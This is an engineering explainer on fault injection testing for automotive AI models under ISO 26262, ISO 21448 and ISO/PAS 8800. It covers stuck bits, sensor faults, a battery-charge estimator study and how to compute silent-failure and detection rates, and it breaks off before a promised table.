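# Fault injection testing of AI models against damaged data, data poisoning, manipulated inputs and IT security threats

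## Fault injection testing and what ISO 26262 recommends

In fault injection testing, an engineer deliberately puts a fault into a technical system, runs the system and records how it responds. Car makers know the method above all from ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adapted from the general industrial standard IEC 61508. Functional safety here concerns the hazards that arise when such a system malfunctions. Many driving functions now rely on AI models trained on data, and testers can also inject faults into the data these models use, such as a blurred camera image, a wrong label in the training set or an input that an attacker has altered. These tests use the same terms and procedure as conventional fault injection.

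### Fault, error and failure

The vocabulary in Part 1 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) distinguishes between faults, errors and failures. A fault is an abnormal condition that can cause part of a system to fail. An error is a discrepancy between a value or condition in the system and the correct one. A failure occurs when a fault takes effect and an intended behaviour stops, permanently or briefly.

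For example, a brake controller might store the pressure the driver requests, in bar, as an eight-bit number. The fault is a defect in the memory chip that holds one bit, the one worth 64, permanently at zero. When the driver brakes gently and requests 40 bar, or 00101000 in binary, that bit should be zero anyway, so the stored number is correct and the fault has no effect. Later the driver brakes hard and requests 100 bar, or 01100100. The memory returns 00100100, which is 36, and this wrong number is the error. If the controller acts on it, the brakes apply about a third of the requested pressure and the car does not slow down as intended, which is the failure.

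A safety mechanism can interrupt this sequence. It is any part of the system that detects or tolerates faults, or brings the system to a safe state. For example, the controller might keep a second copy of the requested pressure elsewhere in memory and compare the two copies before each use. If they differ, it hands over to a plain hydraulic circuit and lights a warning lamp. Without such a mechanism, the brakes stay weak and nobody gets a warning, which is called a silent failure.

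A stuck bit is a permanent fault. ISO 26262 also includes transient faults, such as a bit that flips once, and intermittent faults, which come and go, often because a component is close to breaking down. An error state in a subsystem can be a fault for the larger system. For example, a controller that demands 36 bar is a fault for the braking system as a whole. A tester can therefore either corrupt the memory bit or send the brakes a demand for 36 bar without changing the memory.

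### How a test runs

The tester begins with a fault model, the written description of which faults to inject, where, when, how strongly and for how long. In *Automating Fault Test Cases Generation and Execution for Automotive Safety Validation* (2024), researchers at the Technical University of Clausthal break the choice down into location, type and time. Their own faults act on the signals that pass between components, according to the formula

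f(t) = d · h(t) + O

where h(t) is the healthy signal, d a gain, O an offset and f(t) the signal that the receiving component gets. With d = 1 and O = 5, a pressure sensor reads 5 bar too high. With d = 0.8 and O = 0 it reads a fifth too low. Setting d to zero leaves only the offset, so the signal sticks at a constant value. Lost and delayed messages need separate handling, because they change when a value arrives, if it arrives at all.

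A tester can inject a fault at a set time after the start, at a time drawn from a probability distribution, or when an event occurs, such as the car passing 100 km/h. For the stuck bit, this choice determines the result, because a tester who injects it only during gentle braking will see no effect.

The test requires an injector, a source of realistic inputs (here, a sequence of pedal movements and speeds), and a monitor that logs what the system does. The system can be a pure simulation or a real control unit wired to a simulated car, a setup called hardware-in-the-loop.

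The tester then compares the log with a recording of the same scenario without the fault, which chip engineers call a "golden run". Siemens' *How formal reduces fault analysis for ISO 26262* describes how a fault simulator compares the two recordings to see whether the fault was masked or violated a safety requirement. In the golden run of the hard braking, pressure rises to 100 bar. If the run with the stuck bit looks the same, the fault had no effect in that situation, which is weak evidence, as the 40-bar case shows. If the pressure sags and the hydraulic circuit then takes over, the mechanism has worked. If the pressure stays at 36 bar and the lamp stays off, the tester has found a silent failure.

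Even a correct reaction can come too late. ISO defines the fault detection time interval as the time from when a fault occurs until it is detected. ISO notes that this can be longer than the interval between two checks, because a mechanism may count several errors before it reacts. For example, a comparison that runs every 10 milliseconds and reacts only after three mismatches can take 30 milliseconds to detect a fault. The tester therefore has to set an acceptance criterion, the threshold between pass and fail, before the test. For the brakes, it could be a maximum time until the hydraulic circuit takes over.

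Injecting one fault at a time is not always enough. In an example from ISO's vocabulary, a system compares the readings of two temperature sensors and goes to a safe state if they differ by 5 °C or more. If a tester injects a large offset into one sensor, this mechanism reacts as intended. If both sensors get the same offset, it doesn't react, because the difference stays below 5 °C. ISO calls this a common mode failure.

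Faults can vary in location, type, timing and combination, so there are soon more possible tests than anyone can run. According to the Clausthal researchers, testers who inject faults by hand tend to run a minimum of cases and ignore less obvious scenarios. To address this, they use software that derives the test cases from the written safety requirements. Other groups have built their own generators, but it is hard to tell which is best. Benkendorf, Ganahl and Munaro (2025), in *An ISO 26262-Derived Evaluation Methodology for Automated Fault Injection Test Case Generators*, point out that many published experiments are not reproducible and that their metrics often fit only one use case. They propose common metrics for the distribution, criticality and coverage of the generated tests.

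### ASIL and the meaning of "recommended"

The amount of testing ISO 26262 expects depends on the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which has four levels, from A (least stringent) to D (most stringent). Requirements that need no special safety measures are labelled QM, for quality management, which is not an ASIL. According to *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* (Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, 2023), a developer rates each hazard by exposure (how far people are exposed to it), controllability (how well those involved can still avert harm) and severity (how badly people could be hurt).

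A safety goal inherits the ASIL of the hazard it addresses, as do the requirements that the developer derives from that goal. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, stress that the level stands for a degree of rigour in development. ISO assumes that sufficiently rigorous work reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level. An ASIL D component therefore does not have a measured error rate for its software by virtue of that rating.

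ISO puts this rigour into tables of methods, with a rating for each ASIL. In Part 6, on software, ISO defines the notation:

- "++" means that the method is highly recommended for that ASIL.
- "+" means that it is recommended.
- "o" means that there is no recommendation for or against it.

The last symbol, "o", is easy to misread. Alagarswamy and colleagues, from the German Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the car supplier ZF and the testing company TÜV Informationstechnik, define it as "not recommended". That would make it a mild warning against the method, and ISO gives no such warning. The error doesn't affect the three audit requirements they print in full, because each is rated "++" at every level.

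Where ISO 26262 recommends fault injection, a developer who omits it needs a written argument that the remaining methods suffice. In some of the standard's tables, all the recommended methods apply together, and a developer who replaces one must explain why the substitute meets the requirement. In others, the developer chooses a suitable combination of methods and must justify the choice.

The ASIL of a component can also change during design. Developers may split a safety requirement between two sufficiently independent elements, each of which then has a lower ASIL. If an ASIL D requirement is split into two ASIL B requirements, the recommendations for ASIL B apply to the software units in each element.

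### Where ISO recommends fault injection

The following software ratings are from ISO's tables in the 2018 edition, as reproduced or summarised by two vendors of test tools, Rapita Systems and Parasoft.

| Stage of testing | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D | Reproduced by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software units (Part 6, clause 9.4.2) | + | + | + | ++ | Rapita Systems |
| Software integration (Part 6, clause 10.4.2) | + | + | ++ | ++ | Parasoft |

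Parasoft presents its values as guidance on unit testing, but the table it cites belongs to clause 10.4.2, which covers software integration. If its values apply to integration, they don't contradict Rapita's at ASIL C, and both vendors are right. ISO's stronger recommendation would then start at ASIL C for integrated software and at ASIL D for single units. Neither row contains an "o", the symbol for no recommendation for or against a method.

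A software unit is the smallest piece that developers test on its own. The tester might overwrite a variable, alter a line of code or corrupt a processor register, and then check that the unit handles the fault. In the brake controller, the tester could feed the comparison routine two different pressures and confirm that it reports the mismatch. Once the units run together, the test should show that the report reaches the software that switches to the hydraulic circuit, and that no other routine keeps using the wrong pressure value in the meantime.

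Part 4 covers the system level. ISO divides this work into integrating hardware with software, integrating the complete system, and integrating the system into the vehicle. Testers inject faults at this stage because many safety measures lie idle in normal operation. A brake controller may run for years without a mismatch between its two stored copies, so ordinary test drives never exercise the handover or the code behind it. *Virtualized Fault Injection Methods in the Context of the ISO 26262 Standard* gives this as the reason for the recommendation and lists fault injection as "highly recommended" for ASIL C and D. That rating dates from shortly before the first edition of 2011, so developers have to take the current one from the 2018 tables. In the vehicle, testers can also check whether the driver notices the warning lamp and still stops in time.

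Hardware is the subject of Part 5. Its first edition, ISO (2011), has a clause on hardware integration and testing and an annex on evaluating diagnostic coverage. Engineers inject faults into a chip design to test their assumptions about its safety mechanisms, as Siemens puts it, and from the results they can work out that coverage. Loosely, diagnostic coverage is the share of hardware faults that a safety mechanism catches. ISO defines it more exactly, as the percentage of a hardware element's failure rate that the mechanism detects or controls. For an element that can fail in several ways, this amounts to

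diagnostic coverage = Σ λᵢcᵢ / Σ λᵢ

where λᵢ is the rate of failure mode i and cᵢ the fraction of it that the mechanism detects or controls. Safe faults, which do not noticeably raise the risk of violating a safety goal, normally stay out of the sum.

Diagnostic coverage weights each type of fault by its failure rate. Suppose that a memory chip suffers 80 stuck bits and 20 addressing faults per billion hours of operation, and that the comparison of the two copies catches 99% of the stuck bits but only 60% of the addressing faults. The diagnostic coverage is (80 × 0.99 + 20 × 0.60) / 100, or 91.2%. A tester who injected a thousand faults of each kind and counted the detections would report 79.5%. Fault injection supplies the detected fractions, but the failure rates have to come from reliability data. The measure has no counterpart for software, because a programming mistake is in the code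 from the start and does not occur at an hourly rate.

The Clausthal researchers observe that ISO 26262 recommends fault injection throughout development without specifying where or when to inject faults, which leaves that decision to the developer. Two companies can therefore both follow the "++" recommendation for ASIL D and run very different tests.

### The third edition

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still valid in October 2026. ISO has listed Part 6 as due for revision since July 2025, and a draft of its third edition has reached the enquiry stage, in which ISO's national members comment and vote. The parts are being revised at different speeds. The Serbian standards body's catalogue gives 14 October 2026 as the date of ISO's ballot on Part 8 (supporting processes), while an Albanian catalogue entry from March 2026 still listed ISO's revision of Part 4 as a working draft.

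The certification company UL wrote in *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) that it did not expect the third edition to be published before 2027. In the Chinese version of the post, UL expects the new edition to adapt Part 6 to machine learning and add guidance on handling training data. Until then, developers of AI functions work with software requirements that ISO wrote for conventional programs.

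### Learned models and the neighbouring standards

A learned model is a program whose behaviour depends on parameters that a training procedure has fitted to data. In cars, it is usually a neural network. To build one that recognises traffic signs, developers collect a large set of photographs and label each with the sign it shows. The training procedure feeds the photographs through the network, compares each output with the label and adjusts the parameters, often millions of numbers, to bring the outputs closer to the labels. The developers then install the model in the car, where it classifies new images. Developers train a model because nobody can write down complete rules for such a task. Salay and Czarnecki ask, for example, what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. A learned model can misclassify a sign while the chip and the code around it work exactly as designed,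 so it needs tests beyond those in ISO 26262.

Three related standards cover parts of this topic. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without any defect, for example when a sensor or algorithm reaches its limits or a driver misuses a function in a foreseeable way. ISO/SAE 21434 covers vehicle cybersecurity, where "fault injection" also refers to an attack on chips. ISO/PAS 8800, the most recent of the three, addresses the safety of AI in road vehicles.

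## Why a learned model needs tests beyond ISO 26262

ISO wrote the fault injection tests in ISO 26262 for hardware and conventional programs. The case for injecting faults into data as well runs in five steps:

1. A learned model's behaviour comes from its training data. Nobody has written down the correct output for each case.
2. In use, the model decides from its input alone and has no independent knowledge that would expose a false input.
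3. Wrong data can therefore cause a dangerous output while the hardware and the code work as designed.
4. The tests in ISO 26262 target faults in hardware and software elements, and the safety mechanisms that deal with those faults.
5. Developers therefore have to inject faults into the data too.

The conclusion holds, but most of the steps are too strong as they stand. Two formulas show where data enter:

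θ = T(D, a, s)

y = f(x; θ)

The training procedure T turns the training set D, the design choices a and the random starting values s into the parameters θ. In the car, the model f uses these parameters to turn an input x into an output y. Wrong data can enter through D before the car is driven, or through x on the road.

### Training data in place of a specification

A specification covers every input of a given kind, possibly infinitely many. For example, "If the two stored pressures differ, switch to the hydraulic circuit" applies to any pair of pressures. A training set contains only examples, and Salay and Czarnecki point out that nobody can guarantee that these represent every input the model will receive. Dangerous situations are often rare, so the set may contain few of them. Testing the model on its own training set proves little, because training fitted the model to those examples.

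Salay and Czarnecki also calculated how much of ISO 26262 depends on having a specification. They gave each software method in Part 6 a weight of 1 if ISO recommends it at a given ASIL and 2 if ISO highly recommends it, then averaged the weighted share of methods that developers could still use over the four ASILs. Without a specification, 50% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods remain, even if engineers can read the model's inner workings. With a specification but an unreadable model, 26% of the verification methods and 97% of the testing methods remain, so a missing specification rules out far more of the testing methods than an unreadable model does.

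Fault injection suffers less from this than most tests, because the golden run can replace part of the specification. A tester can compare the model's outputs for a blurred image and the sharp original without a general definition of a pedestrian. However, the comparison only shows whether the blur changed the output. If the output for the sharp image was wrong, the golden run is an incorrect reference.

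Training data alone doesn't determine how a model behaves. *Automotive safety and machine learning* (Henriksson, Borg and Englund, 2018) notes that networks can behave differently when their training starts from different random weights. Developers also often take a finished general-purpose model and train it further for their own task, which changes its parameters. According to *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024), this makes any earlier proof about the model obsolete. A fault injection result therefore applies to one trained model, and developers can't carry it over to the next version just because the data stayed the same.

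Developers can also write requirements for a learned model, as long as these are statistical. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for the British Standards Institution, gives the example of a model that looks for stop signs. It has to detect them in 95% of the frames in which a sign stands within 80 metres on the car's planned path, and place them within 1.2 metres of their true position. These requirements don't specify which frames may fail. If the developer averages over all frames, a model can meet the 95% by missing a few scattered frames on every approach or by missing every frame on one approach in twenty. The car has many more chances to detect the sign when the misses are scattered, but it may drive straight past if the model misses every frame. Testers can inject dirt or glare to find out which conditions make the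 model miss a sign for a whole approach.

### What the model knows and what the vehicle knows

The model's parameters contain regularities learned from the training examples, which can help it recognise a slightly blurred sign. But they contain no information about the road ahead at that moment, so the model has no second source to check a false image against.

Recurrent models also use earlier inputs, but this gives them only limited protection against faulty data. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of one such model at RISE, a Swedish research institute. The model estimates the charge left in a battery from 300 successive readings of voltage, current and temperature, all of which come from the same three inputs. If a brief fault corrupts a few readings, the estimate can still draw on the rest, but a bit that sticks at the start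 makes the whole history wrong.

The RISE team injected that kind of permanent fault. They fixed one bit of one input at 0 or 1 from the beginning of a discharge and ran the trained model on the corrupted data. They compared its estimates with those from the clean data by the root mean square error

RMSE = √( (1/n) Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)² )

where yᵢ is the estimate from clean data, ŷᵢ the estimate from corrupted data and n the number of estimates.

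The program first scales each reading to a value between 0 and 1 and stores it as a 64-bit floating-point number. Bits 2 to 12 of this number hold the exponent, which sets its magnitude. If bit 11 sticks at 1, a stored value of 0.8 stays the same because that bit is already 1. A value of 0.3 becomes 1.2, which a simple range check would catch, but 0.2 becomes 0.8, which is within the permitted range and looks like a normal reading.

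Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors in the estimates, followed by faults in the current and then the temperature. When bits were stuck at 0, the temperature input changed the most, probably because its scaled value stays close to 1 and so has furthest to fall, but this fault disturbed the estimates the least. A tester therefore can't infer the error in the output from the size of the damage to the input, and has to run the model. The error also depended on the charge level. With bit 11 of the voltage stuck at 1, significant errors appeared only below about 44% charge.

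This evidence comes from one ready-made model, with data from one type of battery cell at 25 °C. The RMSE measures the distance from the clean estimate, which may differ from the true charge.

A vehicle usually has more information than its model, so the phrase "solely on input data" applies only to the model. In Hawkins's example, a pre-processing stage can reject images that are too dark or too noisy, or that show signs of camera damage, and the vehicle can then go to a safe state. Other sensors feed the same database of surrounding objects, and the car's GPS position can help judge whether a stop sign is likely there.

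Each of these additions leaves a gap. An image check can accept a sharp, well-lit photograph of an altered sign. A map can confirm a permanent stop sign, but it may lack a temporary speed limit at roadworks. Radar detects an obstacle but can't read a sign. Heavy snow can impair several sensors at once, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Rule-based checks have a similar weakness. Skoglund and colleagues propose a simple monitor without AI that uses voltage and temperature to block a charge estimate that could lead to overheating. They stress that the monitor must be able to intervene in every failure mode of the model. Otherwise, some safety requirements still apply to the model. Voltage and temperature are also two of the model's three inputs. If the monitor and the model take voltage from the same sensor, one fault can cause errors in both, much as an equal offset in two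 temperature sensors goes undetected when their readings are compared. Skoglund and colleagues have not yet evaluated the monitor.

Testers therefore have to inject the same fault at two levels. They test the model alone to see how its output changes, and the whole function to see whether the vehicle can detect the error in time using its other information.

### Wrong outputs without a defect

*Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack in which someone puts a specially designed sticker on a stop marking on the road. The camera transmits the scene accurately, but the recognition model fails to detect the marking, so the planning software continues as if there were no stop. This happens without a hardware failure or a programming error. Attackers can also manipulate the training data, which the German BSI considers more likely when developers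 use data or pre-trained models from outside sources.

The battery experiment is a less clear case because a stuck bit is normally a hardware fault, but the program running the model still did what its programmers intended. The RISE team left out the first two bits because a fault there could make a number so large that the program would raise an exception. An exception would at least draw attention to the problem, whereas with faults in the other bits the program continued with wrong numbers.

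Whether a wrong output is dangerous depends on what the vehicle does with it. Skoglund and colleagues worry most about estimates of battery charge that are too low. A charging system that uses such an estimate may overcharge the battery, which can release gas into the passenger compartment or, in extreme cases, start a self-heating reaction.

### Wrong signals in ISO 26262

The fourth step is too narrow, because ISO 26262 already deals with some wrong input data. Skoglund and colleagues report that Part 5 of the standard lists typical sensor failure modes: signals that are out of range, offset, stuck at a value within the valid range, or oscillating. A tester can put such signals on the interface between two components, as the Clausthal researchers did with their gains and offsets. The RISE team also assigns fault injection tests to mechanisms that compare redundant inputs or check sensors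 against each other.

These failure modes suit a signal that consists of one number at a time, such as a voltage, but a camera image consists of millions of numbers. Blur can make the sign unreadable even when every pixel is within range and none is stuck. The tester therefore needs fault models for blur, glare and dirt, each with a scale for its strength. The sticker on the road marking isn't a sensor failure, because the camera correctly records what is there.

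Training data never pass through an interface in the car, so testers cannot inject faults into them there. By the time engineers test the finished control unit, a wrong label has already influenced the model's parameters. To inject this fault, a tester has to alter the training set, retrain the model and compare the new model with the original.

The purpose of the test can also change. In the brake controller, the tester checks whether a safety mechanism reacts. If there is no such mechanism for a misread sign, the test has to measure how much the output changes as the fault gets stronger.

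### The assessments of 2018

Researchers saw a place for fault injection in machine learning well before a standard for AI in cars existed. Salay, Czarnecki and Rodrigo Queiroz assessed which of the methods that Part 6 of ISO 26262 lists for software units suit a learned model. According to a summary by Henriksson and colleagues, ISO highly recommends 27 of the 34 methods at ASIL D, and seven of these needed adaptation, including inspection, static code analysis and branch coverage. The fault injection test was already applicable to machine learning.

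Henriksson and colleagues then asked two automotive safety experts to comment on the ASIL D methods, first in writing and then in interviews. Both advised moving requirements from the finished network to its training and architecture, designing test cases more carefully, and examining how sensitive the model is to disturbances.

The interview study calls branch coverage, the share of a program's decision branches that the tests have executed, irrelevant for neural networks. It recommends checking whether a slight change to the input causes a large change in the output. It also describes fault injection as "very important for ML" because the method allows broad tests of the possible inputs.

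Two interviews are weak evidence, and the researchers present the study as a first step. "Applicable" means only that a tester can carry out the method on a learned model. It doesn't specify which data faults to inject. Four years later, the BSI's *AIMobilityAuditPrep* (2022) reported that appropriate standards for AI-specific risks were still missing.

### ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434

A critic could accept all this but object that fault injection is unnecessary because existing standards already cover these hazards. ISO 21448, which ISO (2022) extended to all levels of driving automation, would cover a blurred image, and the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 would cover a manipulated sign.

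However, ISO 21448 does not cover every learned model. It applies where safety depends on proper situational awareness based on sensors and algorithms. The introduction to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) mentions an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance as a case outside ISO 21448. Skoglund and colleagues did not apply the standard to their battery model because it involved no camera, radar or similar complex sensor. While ISO 21448 was still in development, Salay and Czarnecki also objected that it addressed performance limits in the hazard analysis and in vehicle tests but had no software development requirements comparable to Part 6 of ISO 26262.

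Data faults don't fit neatly under cybersecurity. Ullrich and colleagues argue that safety and security are more closely linked in AI systems because these systems process whatever the environment presents to them. The attacker with the sticker, for example, never touches the vehicle's network or its control units. Safety and security are even harder to separate in the training data. A wrong label can be an employee's mistake or sabotage, but the same wrong labels lead to the same model either way. Testers need to try deliberately chosen errors as well as random ones, because a saboteur would choose the most harmful labels.

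Developers who have sorted the hazards under the right standard still don't know how a particular model reacts to them. Testing on images kept out of training may not show this either, because those images usually come from the same collection as the training images. If the labellers misread one type of sign throughout the collection, the test labels contain the same mistake as the training labels, and the model scores well for repeating it. Similarly, images from clean cameras reveal little about how the model handles images from dirty ones. Natural examples of a fault may be rare, and nobody knows exactly what was wrong with each one, whereas testers who inject a fault know what they changed and by how much. The fifth step is therefore sound for data faults that could lead to harm in the given use, but it may not be worth the effort for others.

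### Causes of AI errors in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a Publicly Available Specification, in December 2024 to fill part of this gap. Its scope covers risks from insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements in the vehicle. It adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 for insufficient performance.

According to Skoglund and colleagues, the trained model falls under ISO/PAS 8800, while a pre-processing component that doesn't use AI stays under ISO 26262, even if it is part of the AI system. In the stop sign example, a programming error in the code that resizes images would fall under ISO 26262, while a model's failure to detect correctly resized signs would fall under ISO/PAS 8800.

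Clause 6.7 deals with error concepts, fault models and causal models. Its three parts cover the cause-and-effect chain, classes of root causes, and the classification of errors by their impact on safety.

UL illustrates the chain with an animal on the road. The specification was insufficient, so the training set contained no animals of this kind. When one appears in front of the car, the model fails to detect it or misclassifies it, and the car may hit it. Encountering the animal is the triggering condition that reveals the insufficiency, just as hard braking revealed the stuck bit in the brake controller. Here, however, the chain starts with an omission that may be years old rather than with a broken part.

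The right fix for a failure depends on its cause. In their work on safety analysis for AI systems, Skoglund and colleagues list the safety requirements, the datasets and the model's design as possible sources of failure. If a model fails to recognise deer because no requirement covered them, developers have to change the requirement first. If the requirement existed but the images were missing, they need more data. If the model had both and still fails, its design may be at fault. Testers can check for the same causes after a failed fault injection test, for example when a model stops detecting any signs in light rain.

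How much an error matters depends on its effect on safety. One ISO/PAS 8800 requirement that Hawkins lists is to reduce the risk from "contributing AI errors" of the AI components. His stop sign example shows why developers need to distinguish between errors. A model that misses the sign in a single frame usually detects it in the next, but the same kind of error becomes a hazard if it lasts until the car is too close to brake comfortably.

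### Testing under ISO/PAS 8800

ISO covers verification and validation in clause 12, with subclauses on methods for testing AI components, virtual and physical testing, and evaluating safety-related performance. An annex analyses the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning. In its August 2024 draft, ISO divided the main content into guidance on Part 4 (system level) and Part 6 (software).

The introduction gives little reason to expect a fixed list of data faults and thresholds. ISO explains that it can't set detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk because the applications vary so much and the technology changes so quickly. It concentrates on principles for a safety argument that each project has to build for itself. Two employees of CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, have proposed linking test methods for machine learning to ASILs to close gaps in both standards.

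Skoglund and colleagues recommend complementing the traditional methods with methods made for AI, such as statistical tests with confidence intervals, searches that use the model's gradients to find difficult inputs, and robustness tests with noise or other disturbances. For the battery model, they chose a robustness test and carried it out as fault injection.

The fault injection experiment ran on a Python implementation with recorded data. According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 also requires developers to identify the differences between the development environment and the one in which the model will run, and to evaluate their possible effect on safety. For example, a control unit might store the scaled voltage in 16 bits instead of 64. The exponent would then occupy different bits, and the team would have to repeat the injections in the new format.

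## Damaged input data

A voltage reading can go wrong in the sensor, on the line to the control unit, or in the code that scales it for the battery model. Rain or glare can spoil a camera image before the light reaches the lens. This kind of damage is accidental, and testers reproduce it by injecting faults into the inputs of a trained model. Wrong labels in the training data can also be accidental, but testers have to retrain the model to test their effect.

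### Four origins of damage

The origin of the damage determines which parameters a tester has to set and which later stages of processing could still detect it.

| Origin | Examples | Strength | Place | Onset and duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | Rain, fog, glare, a dirty sign | Density of the fog, share of the sign under dirt | The air, one object, the direction of the sun | Seconds for glare, hours for fog |
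| Sensor | Dead pixels, noise, drift, miscalibration | Number of dead pixels, size of the offset, angle of tilt | Certain pixels, one laser beam, the mounting | Sudden or gradual, often permanent |
| Transmission | Lost, late, repeated or frozen frames | Share of frames lost, length of the delay | One sensor's data or several | Often a short burst |
| Preprocessing | Wrong scaling, wrong number format, swapped colours | Scale factor, or simply on or off | One processing step or one input | From installation until someone corrects the code |

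Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, published a toolkit with 94 injection routines for recordings from cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Most of the faults come in four strengths, from mild to extreme. For fog, the lidar routine uses two formulas:

I(r) = I₀(r) · exp(−2σr)

V = 3.912 / σ

Here I₀ is the intensity of a pulse reflected from distance r in clear air, I its intensity in fog, and σ the share of light that the fog removes per metre. The factor 2 accounts for the pulse crossing the fog twice. The routine deletes every reflection from beyond the visibility V. With σ = 0.02, a reflection from 50 metres keeps 13.5% of its intensity, and the routine deletes everything beyond 196 metres. Possenti and colleagues use V only as a simple scale for severity, because a real lidar may lose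 its reflections at a different distance.

The location of the damage matters most when two kinds of damage look alike in a single image. Dirt on a sign moves and grows with the sign as the car approaches, while dirt on the lens stays at the same pixels and is still there when the next sign appears. The toolkit therefore keeps the pattern of a cracked or dirty lens fixed for as long as the fault lasts, but draws new random values for each frame when the damage is fleeting. For slow ageing, it can increase the damage step by step from mild to extreme.

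Miscalibration is harder to spot than dirt on a sensor. A lidar that has been knocked one degree out of alignment places an object 50 metres away almost 90 centimetres from its true position, yet its data look normal. Only a comparison with another sensor can reveal the shift.

Transmission faults deliver a frame intact but at the wrong time. The toolkit delays frames by one, two, four or eight positions, which is 0.1 to 0.8 seconds for a camera that takes ten images per second. At 50 km/h, a car travels 11 metres in 0.8 seconds. To simulate a crash of the camera's driver software, the toolkit repeats the last good image. In the same situation, the lidar delivers an empty frame, which is much easier to detect. The test setup in *FaultGene* (2026) also delays the timestamps of sensor data, and counts a frame as lost when the delay exceeds what the perception model tolerates. Testers should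 try delays on both sides of that limit, because a vehicle that handles missing frames well may still handle slightly late ones badly.

The toolkit covers errors in the sensor's own software but not in the code that prepares data for the model. For example, this code might convert a battery voltage to a value between 0 and 1 by subtracting the lowest voltage and dividing by the range. If the range runs from 2.8 to 4.2 volts, a reading of 3.5 volts becomes 0.50. If a programmer mistakenly enters 2.5 as the lowest voltage, the same reading becomes 0.59. The sensor works correctly and the scaled value is plausible, but the model's estimates are based on wrong input.

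Damage from different origins can also combine. For example, a cracked lens lets moisture in, and the condensation scatters light along the crack. Possenti and colleagues have separate routines for such pairs and otherwise apply at most one fault per frame. They assign damage from the scene mainly to ISO 21448, and faults in the sensor's hardware, calibration and software mainly to ISO 26262. A cracked lens with condensation involves both standards, so a developer who tests for each standard separately may never test the combination.

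### An injection run

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a car still recognises stop signs with mud on the camera lens.

1. The tester picks a recording of a car approaching a stop sign, with 200 images taken over 20 seconds.
2. The unchanged images go through the model and its safety mechanisms. This is the golden run. If the model misses the sign even here, the tester sets the recording aside, because a miss with mud on the lens would prove nothing about the mud.
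3. The injector adds a patch of mud that covers 15% of the image on the right-hand side, from image 60 to the end. It also stores the random numbers behind the patch, so that the tester can repeat the run exactly.
4. The damaged images go through the same model and the same safety mechanisms.
5. The tester compares the two runs and records the outcome as correct, wrong but flagged, or a silent failure.

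The injector has to add the mud patch before any check that might detect it. If it adds the patch after the stage that rejects unusable images, that stage cannot reject the altered image, and the test makes the vehicle look worse than it is.

The tester also has to decide what counts as one output. Missing the sign in a few images doesn't matter if the car still stops in time, so the sensible unit for this test is the car's whole approach to the sign. The output is correct if the car recognises the sign early enough to brake comfortably. It is wrong but flagged if the car misses the sign and a safety mechanism reports the dirty lens while there is still time to react. If the car misses the sign and the report comes too late or never, the run is a silent failure. For a numerical output such as the battery charge, the tester needs a tolerance instead, for example five percentage points.

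Recorded images don't change in response to what the software does. If the damaged images make the software brake, the next recorded image still shows the view from a car that kept going. Testers can therefore use recordings to examine what the model recognises, but they need a simulation or a real vehicle to find out where the car ends up.

### Two rates from a thousand runs

Suppose the tester repeats this for 1,000 damaged runs. In 850 the output is correct, in 90 it is wrong but flagged, and in 60 it is wrong and nothing flags it. Two rates follow:

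silent-failure rate = 60 / 1,000 = 6%

detection rate = 90 / (90 + 60) = 60%

Either rate alone can mislead, as a comparison with two other invented systems shows.

| System | Correct | Wrong but flagged | Silent failures | Silent-failure rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 850 | 90 | 60 | 6% | 60% |
| B | 940 | 0 | 60 | 6% | 0% |
| C | 500 | 300 | 200 | 20% | 60% |

Systems A and B have the same silent-failure rate, but B achieves it only through a more robust model. B's safety mechanisms caught no errors, so if thicker mud makes the model fail more often, every additional error will be silent. Its developer should therefore work on the mechanisms. System C's safety mechanisms are as good as A's, but C fails silently more than three times as often because its model makes more mistakes, so its developer should improve the model first.

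A mechanism that flags every output reaches a detection rate of 100% but makes the function useless, so the tester also has to count the false alarms in the golden runs. The tester has to count flags on correct outputs in the damaged runs separately, because a warning about a muddy lens can be welcome even if the model has only just managed to read the sign.

Neither rate is the probability of a failure on the road, because the tester put mud on the lens in every run. To estimate that probability, the developer also needs to know how often each kind of damage occurs:

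P(silent failure) = Σ p_c · s_c

where p_c is the share of approaches with damage c and s_c the silent-failure rate under that damage. If one approach in 200 involves a muddy lens and 6% of these end in a silent failure, mud causes a silent failure in 3 of 10,000 approaches. This only holds if the injected mud affects the model as real mud does, and if the test used the same mixture of light and heavy dirt as the road. A tester can push s_c down simply by injecting thin mud. Whether 1,000 runs are enough is a separate matter of test coverage.

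### Stuck bits in the battery estimator

The battery experiment by Skoglund and colleagues shows how strongly the choice of faults affects such a rate. Their model is a long short-term memory network, a recurrent network whose cells can retain information over many steps. Other researchers had trained it on six discharge cycles of an LG lithium-ion battery cell. The model produces one estimate for every 300 readings, independently of its earlier estimates.

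Skoglund and colleagues assessed the estimator as if it were a sensor. They examined which sensor failure modes from ISO 26262 a simple monitor could handle and which remained a concern for the model under ISO/PAS 8800. The remaining concerns were detecting deviations during operation, comparing the model's output with expected behaviour on test patterns, and responding to readings outside the valid range. The injection experiment addressed the comparison on test patterns, but it covered only stuck bits and not offsets, which belong to the same concern.

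Sticking each of bits 3 to 64 at 0 and at 1 in each of the three inputs gave 372 different faults, which vary enormously in size. The following table, calculated from the number format, shows how a bit stuck at 0 affects a scaled reading of 0.8.

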